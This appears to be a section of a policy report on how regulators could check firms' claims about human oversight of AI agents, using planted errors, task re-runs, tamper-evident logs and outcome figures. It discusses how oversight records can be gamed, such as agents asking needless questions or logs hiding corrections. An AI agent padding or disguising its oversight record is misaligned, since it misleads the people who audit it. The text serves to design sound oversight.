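The most direct way to check whether reviewers are paying attention is to plant problems for them to catch. Airports do this with threat image projection, software that inserts images of guns, knives or bombs into X-rays of real bags. If the screener flags the bag, the software reveals that the threat was artificial. It also records hits and misses, so airports can measure detection during ordinary shifts even though real bombs are extremely rare.

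Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands used much the same method. It changed only the text that testers saw, so approving the command didn't run anything dangerous. A regulator could have firms run such tests during everyday use. For example, an accounts department might occasionally show its clerk an invoice with the wrong bank details, and block the payment automatically if she approved it.

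The regulator or an outside auditor should supply the planted errors, because the firm would choose ones that are easy to spot. Each error should be indisputably wrong. Otherwise the auditor can't tell inattention from disagreement, as may have happened with the call to the airport in Yan's study. The auditor also has to count how often reviewers reject good work, because a clerk who refused every payment would catch every planted error. The errors should be spread over the whole shift, since Anthropic's testers did much worse after 50 prompts.

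Measuring a catch rate precisely takes many planted errors. If a department catches 24 out of 30, its catch rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 92%. A small firm might need a year to plant 30 errors without filling its clerks' queue with fakes. Too many fakes would also distort the result, because reviewers who expect an error every hour will look harder than usual. Staff may resent the tests, and a fault in the system that blocks planted payments could send real money to the wrong account.

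Under a floor, a regulator could refuse to count approvals from any department whose catch rate was too low, which would make the £120 contractor useless to the firm. Under a ceiling, a good catch rate would support a firm's claim that its staff rarely intervene because its agent rarely goes wrong.

A related method measures automation bias directly. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, cites a proposal to count the cases in which a person drops a correct first judgement for a wrong suggestion from the system. A claims reviewer could record her own decision on a sample of cases before seeing the machine's. She would have to decide those cases twice, but the record would show what she would have decided on her own, which an ordinary approval log can't.

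### Re-running tasks with the help withheld

The replays described earlier for weighting interventions can also detect padding. An auditor re-runs a random sample of tasks without human help. If the agent asks a question, it gets a standard reply, such as "use your judgement". If the agent does as well as before, its questions probably weren't necessary.

The auditor can also look for human work hidden in the firm's instructions by replacing them with a standard brief. Suppose the agent completes 95% of tasks with the firm's instructions and 60% with the brief. The difference shows how much the agent depends on the firm's instructions, but someone has to read them to tell whether they are a legitimate manual or a list of answers.

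Small samples will miss modest effects. If an agent succeeds on 92% of tasks with help and 85% without, a difference that large could easily arise by chance with 100 tasks in each condition, but is unlikely to with 400. Larger samples are hard to get because each run uses computing time, somebody has to grade the results, and work that involves customers or suppliers often can't be replayed.

Re-runs are better for checking answers, hints and corrections. But a careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong gets no credit in a re-run, so approvals are better checked with planted errors.

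### Log audits

Auditors first need logs that firms can't rewrite undetected. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a short code, called a hash, calculated from that entry and the one before it. Changing an old entry would change every later hash. If a firm sends its latest hash to the regulator each night, it can't edit its records of last month's interventions without producing hashes that don't match the ones the regulator holds.

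This safeguard is cheap to run, but it protects only what the firm records. If the software labels a correction a "new task" from the start, the log will preserve the false label, so the regulator also has to define the events. A useful record would include when a prompt appeared, when it was answered, whether a person or software answered it, what the reviewer could see, and what changed as a result. Logs this detailed will contain customers' data and reveal how fast each employee works, so the firm has to restrict who can read them.

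An auditor can then compare a random sample of sessions with records that the firm keeps for other reasons. If the payment system shows that a clerk changed an amount at 10:42 and the agent's log shows no correction, the log is incomplete. If 5% of sessions have a missing intervention, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. At an hour per session, reconstructing the sample takes one auditor about eight working days. If only 1% of sessions have one, the auditor needs about 300 sessions, or eight weeks, for the same chance. The auditor must pick the sessions after the firm has submitted its hashes, so that the firm can't correct the logs only for sessions it expects the auditor to check.

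### Comparing the rate with outcomes

A regulator should also ask for figures on what went wrong, such as mistaken payments, complaints and security faults, because a falling intervention rate is ambiguous without them. These figures can expose padding. A firm's approvals are suspect if it reports a huge number of them but makes as many mistakes as firms that report few.

Anthropic made a comparison like this using Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for was more common in sessions with manual approval (6.3%) than in those in auto mode (2.4%). Users chose their own mode and may have based the choice on the work they were doing, so the difference doesn't show that approvals cause harm or that auto mode prevents it. The figures also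 cover only flagged sessions and rely on a model's grades.

Firms can also game outcome figures, most easily by not looking for mistakes. Having an outside inspector check a random sample of finished work would avoid this problem, but it would repeat some of the supervision. Outcome figures, like crash reports, also give little warning of rare disasters.

### What a regulator could verify today

Many firms would have little to show an inspector, since only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey reported logging or auditing their agents' actions. Where logs exist, a regulator could check some of a firm's claims but would have to accept many others without verification.

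| Claim | What a regulator could check | What it would have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks before acting | The settings, and a test run | That users haven't turned the prompts off since |
| Staff approved 10,000 actions | Approval records, if the product keeps them | That somebody read the prompts |
| Staff seldom had to correct the agent | Logged interruptions and corrections | That staff felt free to intervene, and did so inside the product |
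| Staff spent 6 minutes per agent hour | The agent's running time | Most of the human minutes |
| A person reviewed the finished work | A signature or sign-off record | The quality of the review |

The regulator could ask the model's supplier for some of the missing information, but the supplier often sees only fragments of its customers' agents. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. This is an upper bound, as is its estimate of human involvement.

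The study relied on individual API requests because Anthropic can't reliably link them into agent sessions. A customer may run dozens of agents through the same account, and one agent may start others. An agent may also send some of its requests to another company's model, so neither supplier has the full record. Suppose a supplier sees 40 requests and signs of eight interventions. People intervened an average of four times per session if the requests came from two sessions, but only once per session if they came from eight. The supplier can calculate a rate of 0.2 interventions per request either way, but it can infer little from that rate about how long any agent worked alone.

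A regulator could require the customer's software to attach a random session number to every request and pass it on to any agents it starts. Suppliers could then report totals for each session without knowing who the user was. However, if customers decided where sessions began and ended, they could start a new number after every intervention and create many sessions that appear to have run without help. To prevent this, the number would have to stay the same until the agent finished the task its user originally gave it, and auditors would have to check this against the customer's records.
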